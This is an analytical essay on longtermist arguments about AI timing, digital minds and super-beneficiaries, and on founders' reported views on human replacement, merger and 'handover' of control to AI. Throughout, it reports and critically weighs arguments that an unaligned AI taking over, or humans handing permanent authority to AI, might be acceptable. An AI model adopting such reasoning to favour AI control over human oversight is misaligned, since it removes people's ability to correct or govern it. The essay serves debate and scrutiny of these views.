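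A better longtermist argument for haste is that waiting can be dangerous too. Suppose nuclear war and engineered pandemics together carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and a well-behaved superintelligence would end both dangers. Ten years of delay then lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so delay is justified only if it makes AI safer by more than that. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. It also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always help, because a safer method might lead a reckless laboratory to launch sooner.

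Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, the replacement of humans by AI wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe, because the definition concerns the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI that people built. If humans died out and their machines filled the galaxy with happy minds, a longtermist would need a reason other than the number of future lives to object.

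### Digital people in strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that our impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend it, taking the far future to begin in about a hundred years. They use the word "human" for any descendants with at least our moral status, including ones that aren't biological. Their estimates of how many people are still to come rely on a study by Toby Newberry, *How many lives does the future hold*:

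| How far civilisation spreads | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Longtermist estimates of how many future lives are possible are higher if they include digital minds, because such minds could survive long journeys more easily, live in more kinds of places and get more conscious life out of the same energy.

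Very large possible populations can dominate an expected value even when they are unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of a Milky Way settled by digital people contributes 10³⁹ expected lives, a thousand times as many as a certain biological settlement. The essay *Digital minds are most of what matters* concludes that nearly all expected future minds are digital, even for someone fairly sure that digital minds are impossible. Vinding is more doubtful in *Does digital or "traditional" sentience dominate in expectation?* He thinks it is a strong claim that any particular class of beings will be the most numerous, since a kind of artificial system that nobody has invented yet could turn out to be both sentient and common.

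Greaves and MacAskill don't need digital minds to reach their conclusion about AI. Their most restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, leaves out both digital minds and space. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of those catastrophes. The money therefore reduces the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 of it by one in a trillion:

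10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻¹² = 100 lives

Spending $100 on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives, so by this estimate AI safety spending saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar. The weak point is the assumption about what $1 billion of AI safety spending can achieve, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard evidence. The argument still gives people who think computers will never be conscious the same reason as everyone else to worry about AI.

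Digital minds matter more to the question of what happens after an AI takes over. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a ruling AI might want a huge workforce, perhaps made up almost entirely of other AIs, and that those workers' welfare would matter morally. Such a future wouldn't have to be empty, and whether it would be a disaster depends partly on what it would be like to be one of the workers.

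### Sharing resources with minds that need less

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains so much happiness from what it consumes that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers might one day be able to build something similar. They prefer the less pejorative term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being.

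A digital mind could copy itself in moments, live on very little and think thousands of times faster than a person, so that it had thousands of years of experience in one year. It might also feel more pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction that much. Someone designing a digital mind wouldn't have to keep that imbalance.

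In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If such minds already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to "transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom describe this as a consequence of the theory and don't recommend it.

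Less extreme principles also cause problems. An equal basic income for every mind would soon shrink below what a human needs to live on, because digital minds could multiply until the money ran out. One vote for each mind would let whoever could afford the most copies win elections. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could clone themselves at will, we would probably make people share their vote with their clones, so a similar rule for digital minds needn't be prejudice.

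They also propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would lose one part in 10,000. Humans would still be immensely rich, since 0.01 percent of the stars in our supercluster, by Bostrom's count, is a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today.

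The bargain would be hard to keep because digital minds would vastly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, though they worry about whether it is right to engineer someone's consent. People would also have to solve much of the alignment problem first, because an AI that had already taken control would have no need to offer humans even a 0.01 percent share.

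### When an unaligned AI takes over

The standard fear is that a misaligned AI takes over and pursues a goal that is worthless to everyone else. In Bostrom's toy example, the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips. To a longtermist, this is about as bad as extinction because it loses nearly all the value of the future. But that conclusion depends on the AI's goal being as worthless as making paperclips.

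Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked which unaligned AIs we could be happy to see inherit the universe. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90 percent as much as an aligned one. He guessed, though he was very uncertain, that what unaligned AIs did would recover about 25 percent of the value people lost by failing to align them. He thought further reflection could lower that estimate to zero or raise it above 90 percent.

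Christiano doesn't trust the comparison between AIs and children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy, maximising something like profit. He also separates whether an AI can suffer from whether it wants good things. The first affects how we should treat it, but the second matters much more to the long-run future, because whatever is in charge will shape everything else. Compassionate people can easily go from thinking we should be kind to AIs to thinking we should accept whatever AIs choose. Companies may also learn to build AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy.

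Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main example is a civilisation much like ours, produced by simulating evolution on a computer and then given control. Its people would have got their values in much the way we got ours, so it is hard to see why theirs would be much worse. If we were the simulated ones, we would hope to be given control too. Christiano would first test whether the simulated people were nice, meaning roughly that they would hand control to others in their position. He admits that this is a hideously impractical way to build an AI.

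The example shows that a good successor needn't share our exact goals. We can infer little from it about the systems that companies are building now, which didn't evolve in a society where they had to get along. Christiano sees a good unaligned successor as a fallback. He strongly prefers aligned AI, because it would let people go on thinking about what they want before they do anything irreversible.

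Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, is less sure that alignment makes much difference to a utilitarian. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that people judge all unaligned AIs by the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser. A poll he ran on Twitter persuaded him that this explains much of the pessimism among effective altruists. He also disputes the idea that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. Even if humans are certainly conscious and unaligned AIs are only 70 percent likely to be, he argues, the AIs might be more conscious than humans or more interested in creating happiness. He concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though he thinks it clearly helps people alive now.

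Barnett is right that aligned AI would give humans what they want, which is rarely the greatest happiness for the greatest number. People want nice houses, status and healthy children. They also keep billions of animals in factory farms, and they might treat digital minds just as badly. The fair comparison is between what people and AIs would each actually do with the galaxy, and neither outcome would be ideal by utilitarian standards.

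A small number of people who care about creating good lives could create most of humanity's well-being. Suppose they control 1 percent of humanity's resources and spend them on super-beneficiaries, which get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources as everyone else does. They would create about ten times as much well-being as the other 99 percent of humanity. An AI civilisation could match this only if some of its members had similar aims. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that unaligned AIs will probably "share human social and moral concepts", so he sees little reason to consider them less deserving of life and liberty. However, an AI could understand these concepts without caring about them.

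An AI that didn't care about suffering could also produce a future worse than an empty universe. If pain turned out to be an efficient way to control its worker programs, the AI might create a great deal of suffering.

If an unaligned AI is worth 25 percent as much as an aligned one, as Christiano guesses, preventing a takeover saves only 75 percent of the value of the future. By Bostrom's arithmetic, if the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about 7.5 million years instead of 10 million. If the figure is 90 percent, the same reduction is still worth a delay of about a million years. Unaligned AIs would have to be almost exactly as good as aligned ones, on average, before a longtermist could stop caring which kind people built.

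In his 2025 essays on "better futures", William MacAskill argues that longtermists have paid too much attention to whether civilisation survives and too little to how good it will be if it does. Suppose civilisation has a 90 percent chance of surviving, but would on average achieve only 20 percent of its potential value if it did. The expected value of the future is then 18 percent of the best possible. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 20 percent, while doubling the value of the surviving future would raise it to 36 percent.

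This could push a longtermist either way on AI. Someone who thinks that people will waste the future might want wiser machines to make the important decisions, which is a form of handover. An essay from Forethought, a research group, discusses whether AIs should make most high-stakes moral decisions instead of us, and whether this would help somebody seize power, would lock in a mistake, or would work less well than deciding together. Those questions are worth settling before a handover, because one that locked in mediocre values would produce the disappointing future that MacAskill worries about.

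### People who are alive now

These calculations assume that it is good to create happy people. Person-affecting views deny this, holding that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone. On these views, extinction is bad because it kills people, and the trillions of digital people who never come into existence lose nothing. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If Narveson is right, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm people who already exist.

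Shiller's example of heating the planet counts against the strict person-affecting view, which gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that an asteroid could leave nobody behind, whereas there might be a large population whether or not AI takes over. On many milder person-affecting views, how well those lives go still matters.

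Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that utilitarians who care only about people alive now might be less cautious about AI than other utilitarians. People alive now will miss a wonderful future if they die of old age before it arrives, so anyone who cares only about them has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty of ageing.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

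(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 percent

If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or about 33 percent.

A 97 percent risk of death is the point at which launching stops raising average life expectancy, which isn't the same as an acceptable risk. Most people would refuse a pill that gave them a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400 years and otherwise killed them today. They have plans for the next 40 years, and they may not think a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom's later models account for some of this by counting extra years for less or by discounting the future. The first model also compares launching now with never launching, although the practical choice is usually how long to wait.

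Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts out very high and falls slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves quickly and achieves little if it hardly improves. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

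His assumption of a constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. With 40 years left on average, a constant rate means that 1 person in 40 dies each year. If the AI risk is 20 percent now and will be 18 percent in a year, launching now gives each person an 80 percent chance of reaching the long life. Waiting a year gives 0.975 × 0.82, which is also about 80 percent. But the actual death rate of 170,000 people a day is about 62 million a year, or fewer than 1 person in 100. At that rate, waiting a year gives roughly 0.992 × 0.82, or 81 percent, which is slightly better than launching now.

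An average also hides how much people's preferred dates would differ. An 85-year-old with heart disease might reasonably want the operation tomorrow, while a healthy ten-year-old could wait 30 years for a better surgeon and would almost certainly still be alive. Unlike with a real operation, any date one of them chose would also apply to the other.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to quote its surgery metaphor in support of acceleration while ignoring its assumptions. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view.

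The paper supports haste more than *Astronomical Waste* did, but it doesn't support replacing humans with an AI successor. All the benefits in its argument go to people alive now, who would lose them if machines took their place. A founder who wants superintelligence soon so that his parents can live to see it is hoping for almost the opposite of what Derek Shiller proposed.

### Tiny chances and divided opinions

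Reasoning with very large numbers is difficult even for people who think that creating happy lives is good. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many, but it will almost certainly save no one. Most of us would save the 1,000. If that is reasonable, it must sometimes be a mistake to decide by multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values.

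Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but they think the alternatives may be worse. If each gamble in a series has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a far bigger prize, it seems sensible to prefer the next gamble every time, which leads to the absurd one at the end. To avoid it, we have to refuse a tiny drop in probability at some point, however large the prize becomes, and that seems arbitrary.

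They also point out that society's decisions about AI don't involve such tiny chances. They estimate that spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear seat belts against smaller risks. But for someone who gives $10,000, the chance is one in ten billion, and it is much less clear that multiplying the chance by the value at stake gives the right answer.

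Doubts about relying on tiny probabilities weaken the case for a successor more than the case for caution. Greaves and MacAskill reported expert estimates of a 1 to 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from superintelligence. A risk that large deserves attention even if our grandchildren are the only future people. The case for accepting human extinction for the sake of 10⁴⁵ digital lives requires those lives to be possible, conscious, happy and likely to follow. If any of these conditions is very improbable, the argument depends entirely on the size of that number.

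Many people find both the total view and the person-affecting view partly convincing. They could weight each view by multiplying their confidence in it by the value at stake under it, but the total view puts so much value at stake that even slight confidence in it would determine the result. Shulman and Bostrom note that this could mean spending all our resources on super-beneficiaries even if we thought doing so was probably a mistake. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing humans. Bostrom also mentions a "moral parliament", in which each view gets some of the seats and its delegates bargain with the others.

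Members representing the two views could agree on much in such a parliament. On the total view, it matters enormously whether the future goes well, but 20 years of delay or the loss of a billion stars hardly matters. On the person-affecting view, both the outcome and the delay matter, since 20 years could decide whether someone's mother lives to see a cure. The two sides would argue about how long to wait. But the person-affecting members would not vote for an unaligned AI that killed everyone alive, and neither would the total view's members unless they were convinced that it would do at least as well with the galaxy as we would.

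## What founders have said they want: replacement, merger or handover

Philosophers such as Shiller and Bostrom set out their arguments in full, so readers can check each step. The evidence for founders' views is mostly posts, interviews, a blog essay, a manifesto and other people's recollections of a party. The table lists the category closest to what each person has said, including a fourth category, that AI should simply serve people.

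| Person | What they said they want or expect | Closest category | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Free digital minds, which people would join (2015) | Merger, perhaps replacement | Eyewitness reports |
| Elon Musk | People keeping up with AI through implants (to April 2026), superintelligence among the stars (October 2026) | Merger, moving towards acceptance of a successor | Own words, some of them under oath |
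| Sam Altman | People and machines on one team (2017), people keeping "agency" (2026) | Merger, then AI as servant | Own words |
| Marc Andreessen | Machines that work for a much larger human population (2023) | AI as servant | Own words |
| Garry Tan | Faster technology | None | Inference from a profile and an investment |
| Peter Thiel | Immortal, transformed human beings (2025) | Merger, loosely | Own words, under questioning |
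| Dario Amodei | AI under democratic government (2026) | AI as servant | Own words, though critics infer handover |
| Tom Brown | A "handoff" to AI (2025) | Handover, as a forecast | Own words, quoted second-hand |

### Larry Page and the "speciesist" remark

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is probably Silicon Valley's most famous successionist, though he doesn't appear to have set out the view in public. His reputation comes from an argument with Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, which *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) dates to July 2015. In that account, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life.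 Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes Musk as answering that yes, he was "pro-human".

There is good evidence that this argument took place. Metz and colleagues reported it in The New York Times, which spoke to two of the party's guests. The physicist Max Tegmark also heard Page and Musk argue, and described Page's side in his book *Life 3.0* in 2017, years before Musk sued OpenAI. In the passages that Slashdot reprints, Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and says it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. Tegmark added that Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people left such minds free.

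The accounts give different dates for the argument between Musk and Page. The Wall Street Journal essay gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out, and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives 2013. The two men probably had the argument more than once. Isaacson also reports that Musk tried to stop Google from buying the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, telling its founder Demis Hassabis that Page shouldn't control the future of AI, so the two had probably first disagreed before 2015.

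Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk also said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives".

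That goes well beyond the other accounts, in which Page expects people to merge with machines and thinks things will turn out well. Someone can believe both without being content for everyone to die. The remark about extinction comes from Musk, who had a motive to make Page sound bad because he was arguing that he had helped found OpenAI as a charity to counter Google. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and people tend to embellish stories they retell. Courthouse News describes Musk as monotone for most of his testimony and most animated when he talked about Page, which fits either an honest witness with a grievance or a practised storyteller.

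The oath makes the testimony somewhat more credible, because lying in court is a crime. But it is hard to disprove a witness's memory of a conversation at a party eleven years earlier, and Page was neither a plaintiff nor a defendant. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict, but the case was about what OpenAI's founders had promised, so the court didn't have to decide what Page had said.

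Musk and Page fell out over hiring as well as philosophy. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, for OpenAI. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, also connects the end of the friendship to the hiring. Musk's version is therefore one side's account of a broken friendship, and it may be unfair to Page.

In the mid-2010s, Page probably welcomed digital life as the next stage of evolution and thought it was prejudiced to prefer humans. It is much less certain that he would have accepted human extinction, and he may have changed his mind since.

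### Elon Musk's bootloader

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was looking increasingly probable. In his October 2026 post he used the same metaphor more favourably, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for such a bootloader.

In the years between, Musk mostly promoted merger. Neuralink, which he co-founded in 2016, develops brain implants, and he told the court that its goal was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". The idea is that people with a faster connection to computers could keep up with AI. This seems doubtful once the AI does nearly all of the thinking, because a faster connection would not by itself give people control over it.

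Musk also testified that he wanted a future like *Star Trek* rather than *The Terminator*. In *Star Trek*, people command the ship and the computer answers their questions. But according to Parekh, Musk calls Iain M. Banks's Culture novels the best picture of a future with AI. Those novels describe a civilisation run by benevolent AIs called Minds, in which humans have everything they need but little influence on the larger decisions. A handover to AI would produce a future like the Culture's, which is different from the one in *Star Trek*.

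Musk has predicted for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", and it is similarly unclear what he means by this. Parekh thinks Musk feared this outcome in 2015 and now accepts it. NDTV Profit considers the prediction a warning about humanity's standing. The comparison could express dread or resignation, since a Labrador has a comfortable life but no say in where the family lives.

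Teslo also writes that Musk first took an interest in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism, but now seems to have made peace with the possibility. That is a lot to conclude mainly from one post, especially as Musk had told a jury less than six months earlier that AI "could kill us all". The post also suits his business. SpaceX has acquired his AI company, xAI, so he now sells both the rockets and the AI that superintelligence in space would need. Still, his tone has changed since 2014. He once hoped humanity was more than a bootloader, and he no longer sounds very upset that it might not be.

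### Sam Altman and "The Merge"

Sam Altman published his blog essay "The Merge" in December 2017, when he was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and a co-chair of OpenAI. He wrote that humanity could be, in Musk's metaphor, the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or it could work out what a successful merge looks like. He thought merging was probably the best case. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better for people and AIs to be on one team.

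Altman thought the merge had already begun, because people take instructions from their phones and social media affects how they feel. He said it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot. The mild forms don't solve the problem he started with, because a chatbot could still function without its human friend. Only a much deeper merger, in which the AI couldn't function without the person, would remove the conflict.

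Torres points out that Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains well enough for a computer to recreate their minds later. Customers joined the waiting list in 2018 by paying a refundable deposit of $10,000. Signing up is better evidence of what Altman wants than a joke on X, though the sum was trivial for him. It shows only that he would rather be uploaded than die, a much weaker preference than wanting everyone to give up biological life.

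His boast to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me" was about speed, so it doesn't help to classify him.

Altman sounded as if he wanted AI to remain a servant when he said in November 2026, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he also said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Only the first remark clearly states what he wants. The second is about whether the public would accept such a trade, which he could doubt without objecting to the trade himself.

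Altman's essay and his recent remarks are compatible if people who have merged with machines still count as people. But then the agency he wants to protect may belong mostly to those who merge, and he hasn't explained what say anyone who refuses would have. He may also have changed his mind in nine years, or learned that voters dislike talk of merging with machines.

### Andreessen, Tan and Thiel

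Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", from October 2023, is the clearest statement by any of these investors that machines should serve people. Readers could reasonably expect a successionist document from its list of "patron saints", which includes Nick Land, bayeslord and Verdon's pseudonym, along with many less surprising names, such as Adam Smith.

Andreessen borrows Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine", in which technology and markets drive each other forward, but he reverses its meaning. Land thought capital was using people as its material, whereas Andreessen writes that "all the machines work for us" and that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be. He wants the planet to have 50 billion people or more, which would be odd if he hoped that humans would give way to AI. He compares slowing AI down to murder because he believes human patients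 will die without it.

Andreessen gives no good reason to expect that people will always stay in charge. They have been the masters of ploughs and steam engines because those machines can't plan. He therefore states what he wants in the manifesto, but a reader worried about superintelligence will learn little from it about how to get it. A successionist could also support the same policy as Andreessen, building AI as fast as possible, but only the successionist would be pleased if the machines stopped working for us.

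Garry Tan's e/acc label and his stake in Verdon's company aren't enough to show whether he is a successionist, so critics who call him one and admirers who are sure he isn't are both guessing.

In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the software company Palantir, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked again, more bluntly, Thiel answered yes. His reputation on this subject comes largely from that hesitation.

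Thiel then said he also wanted radical change. He described the transhumanist ideal as turning the natural human body into an immortal one, and said it didn't go far enough because people needed to transform their souls as well. This hope is as much Christian as technological, and it doesn't require AI. In the same interview he guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet had, which is far less than one would expect of a successor to humanity.

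The pause is therefore weak evidence that he wants humanity to end. Someone who hopes people will become something quite different might well hesitate over whether that counts as the human race enduring. Still, it is an odd question to find difficult, since most people would have said yes first and then raised the complications.

Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* finds a "misanthropic drift" in the remarks of Thiel, Altman and Page, and gives Musk as a further example. They all expect or want something beyond present humanity, but their ideas differ. Thiel wants to live for ever, Altman wants people and machines to be allies, and Page thought it wrong to hold digital minds back for our sake. A voter who opposes one of these ideas could easily support another.

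### Torres and the people whom "successionism" leaves out

Émile Torres would say that these differences matter less than what the men have in common. In the October 2026 article on labels, which criticises articles by Sigal Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström, Torres compares the machines successionists want with "an invasive species let loose on an island". People who hope to become posthuman object to being displaced by something unrelated to them. Torres expects the two camps to argue increasingly in public about which kind of extinction is better.

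Torres's first example is Altman, who fits the second camp reasonably well because he presented merging as the way to avoid fading out. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a more surprising example, because he is among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. Torres quotes him wondering whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. If that is a fair account of his view, someone can be terrified of the AI that companies are building now and still hope biological humans will eventually give way to something happier.

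The case against Dario Amodei is much weaker. Torres quotes his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he says that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and warns that they carry risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Torres relies instead on the prediction that coexistence with posthumans wouldn't last, which Amodei may not share.

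One could test Torres's claim by asking each founder whether people who refuse every enhancement should be able to keep living on Earth, with children and a share of political power, for as long as they like. A founder who said yes would support something very different from replacement, even if he planned to live inside a computer himself. Torres would reply that the arrangement couldn't last, which is a good reason to ask the founder how he would protect it.

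### Handoverism

The word "handoverism" spread in the autumn of 2026. Parekh takes its definition from Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover". Alexander describes successionism as the view that AI should rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests, and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that putting aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible. The versions he describes include "Night Watchman", "President Claude" and, at the far end, "God".

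Alexander's distinction is useful because a person who wants a wise AI to prevent wars and cure diseases isn't willing to sacrifice people to it. But the handoverist has to be right about the AI, because nobody could remove it once it had permanent authority over the world. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would be asked for its consent. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of a handover so far.

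Many people called handoverists don't want a handover. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by AI also said it was "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. He had given up on the best outcome and was settling for the second-worst. In a post of November 2026, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley defined handoverists as people who believe humanity "should—or inevitably will—" give control to AI, a definition that covers both this employee and people eager for a handover. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, was more careful. He called handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, then added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do."

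An OpenAI employee who posts as roon offered another explanation, which Mowshowitz reprints. He wrote that an organisation tends to end up speeding up AI and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever its original goal. If a company gets better results each time it lets AI make another decision, it may hand over most of its decisions without anyone having argued for doing so.

Among founders, Tom Brown of Anthropic comes closest to openly supporting a handover. Parekh lists him as expecting a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview that Teslo and Gurley both quote. But someone can expect a handoff without wanting one, and a quoted word or two is weak evidence of which he meant.

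The fiercest dispute concerns Brown's colleague Amodei, who called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" in November 2026. The Straits Times quoted that denial alongside two of his earlier remarks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would be ordering humans and other AIs around. In a New York Times interview in February 2026 he said that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The earlier remark was a forecast, and the later one expressed a wish only about those kinds of decision.

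Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, make it reasonable to infer that he supports handover. Those leaders' statements are better evidence of their own views than of Amodei's, because chief executives often disagree with their colleagues. Chief executives also sometimes hide their opinions. Mowshowitz, who is critical of every laboratory's plans, checked Amodei's public record and found his denial consistent with it. The closest he found to an exception was a 2023 company slide that Amodei may not have written or approved.

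Rivals quickly took the other side. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Amodei answered that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since every leading company is selling systems that do more work with less supervision. But so is Anthropic, which reported in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September. Jan Leike, a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic, has also rejected handover, so the company's staff are not unanimous.

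### How common are these views?

An October 2025 essay in The Wall Street Journal called successionists "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Jaron Lanier, its best source on how many there were, thought they were few. But he also said that their ideas regularly came up wherever AI researchers got together, including the idea that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

Both of Lanier's observations could easily be right. Suppose that 3 percent of AI researchers are successionists and that 20 researchers, chosen at random, come to a dinner. The chance that at least one of the guests is a successionist is:

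1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 percent

Someone who went to a dinner like this every week would meet a successionist about twice a month. People with startling opinions also tend to share them, and other guests remember them. A view that 97 percent of researchers reject could therefore seem widespread.

Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the handover view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay. Her estimate is an informed impression from conversations, and people eager to discuss the end of human control are probably easier to meet than those who are not.

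The estimate, as Parekh describes it, includes both people who welcome AI rule and people who are merely resigned to it. Williams cites the same figure as the share of the AI safety community that "supports handover", but people who are resigned to AI rule don't necessarily support it.

Surveys of AI researchers have much better samples, but they mostly ask what researchers expect rather than what they want. The largest well-known one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. Researchers who hope for a worthy AI successor could have given the same answer as those who dread one.

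In another question, researchers rated how likely the long-run effects of human-level AI were to be good or bad, with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Most people would classify it that way, but a successionist could not count an extinction he would welcome as a good outcome. The survey found that 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but this does not show who would be in charge in the good ones.

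A better survey would describe an AI that was kinder and more capable than any human government, and ask researchers whether they would want it to take permanent control if everyone lived on in comfort. It would then ask if they would still want this if humans gradually died out. People who said yes only to the first question would be handoverists, and people who said yes to both would be successionists in the strong sense. The survey would ask separately what they expected to happen, so that people who were merely resigned to AI control weren't counted in either group.

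## How these beliefs entered the founding and decisions of AI laboratories

Founders' hopes matter most when they affect what their companies build. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails, a memo and sworn testimony about some of the founders' decisions, and journalists have reconstructed others. Most of the people involved took superintelligence seriously long before the rest of the industry did, and they argued mainly about which person or company would control it.

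### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Other speakers gave talks with titles such as "Replacing Our Bodies", while Hassabis gave a drier one about how AI researchers could borrow the brain's general methods without copying its wiring.

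According to Business Insider, Hassabis got Thiel's attention by remarking that the bishop and the knight in chess are worth the same but have different strengths, and Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders the next day. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

Thiel had explained his interest in AGI at the previous year's summit. He was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the singularity taking too long, because he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He also stood to make money. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000 percent, which would have turned £1.4 million into about £71 million.

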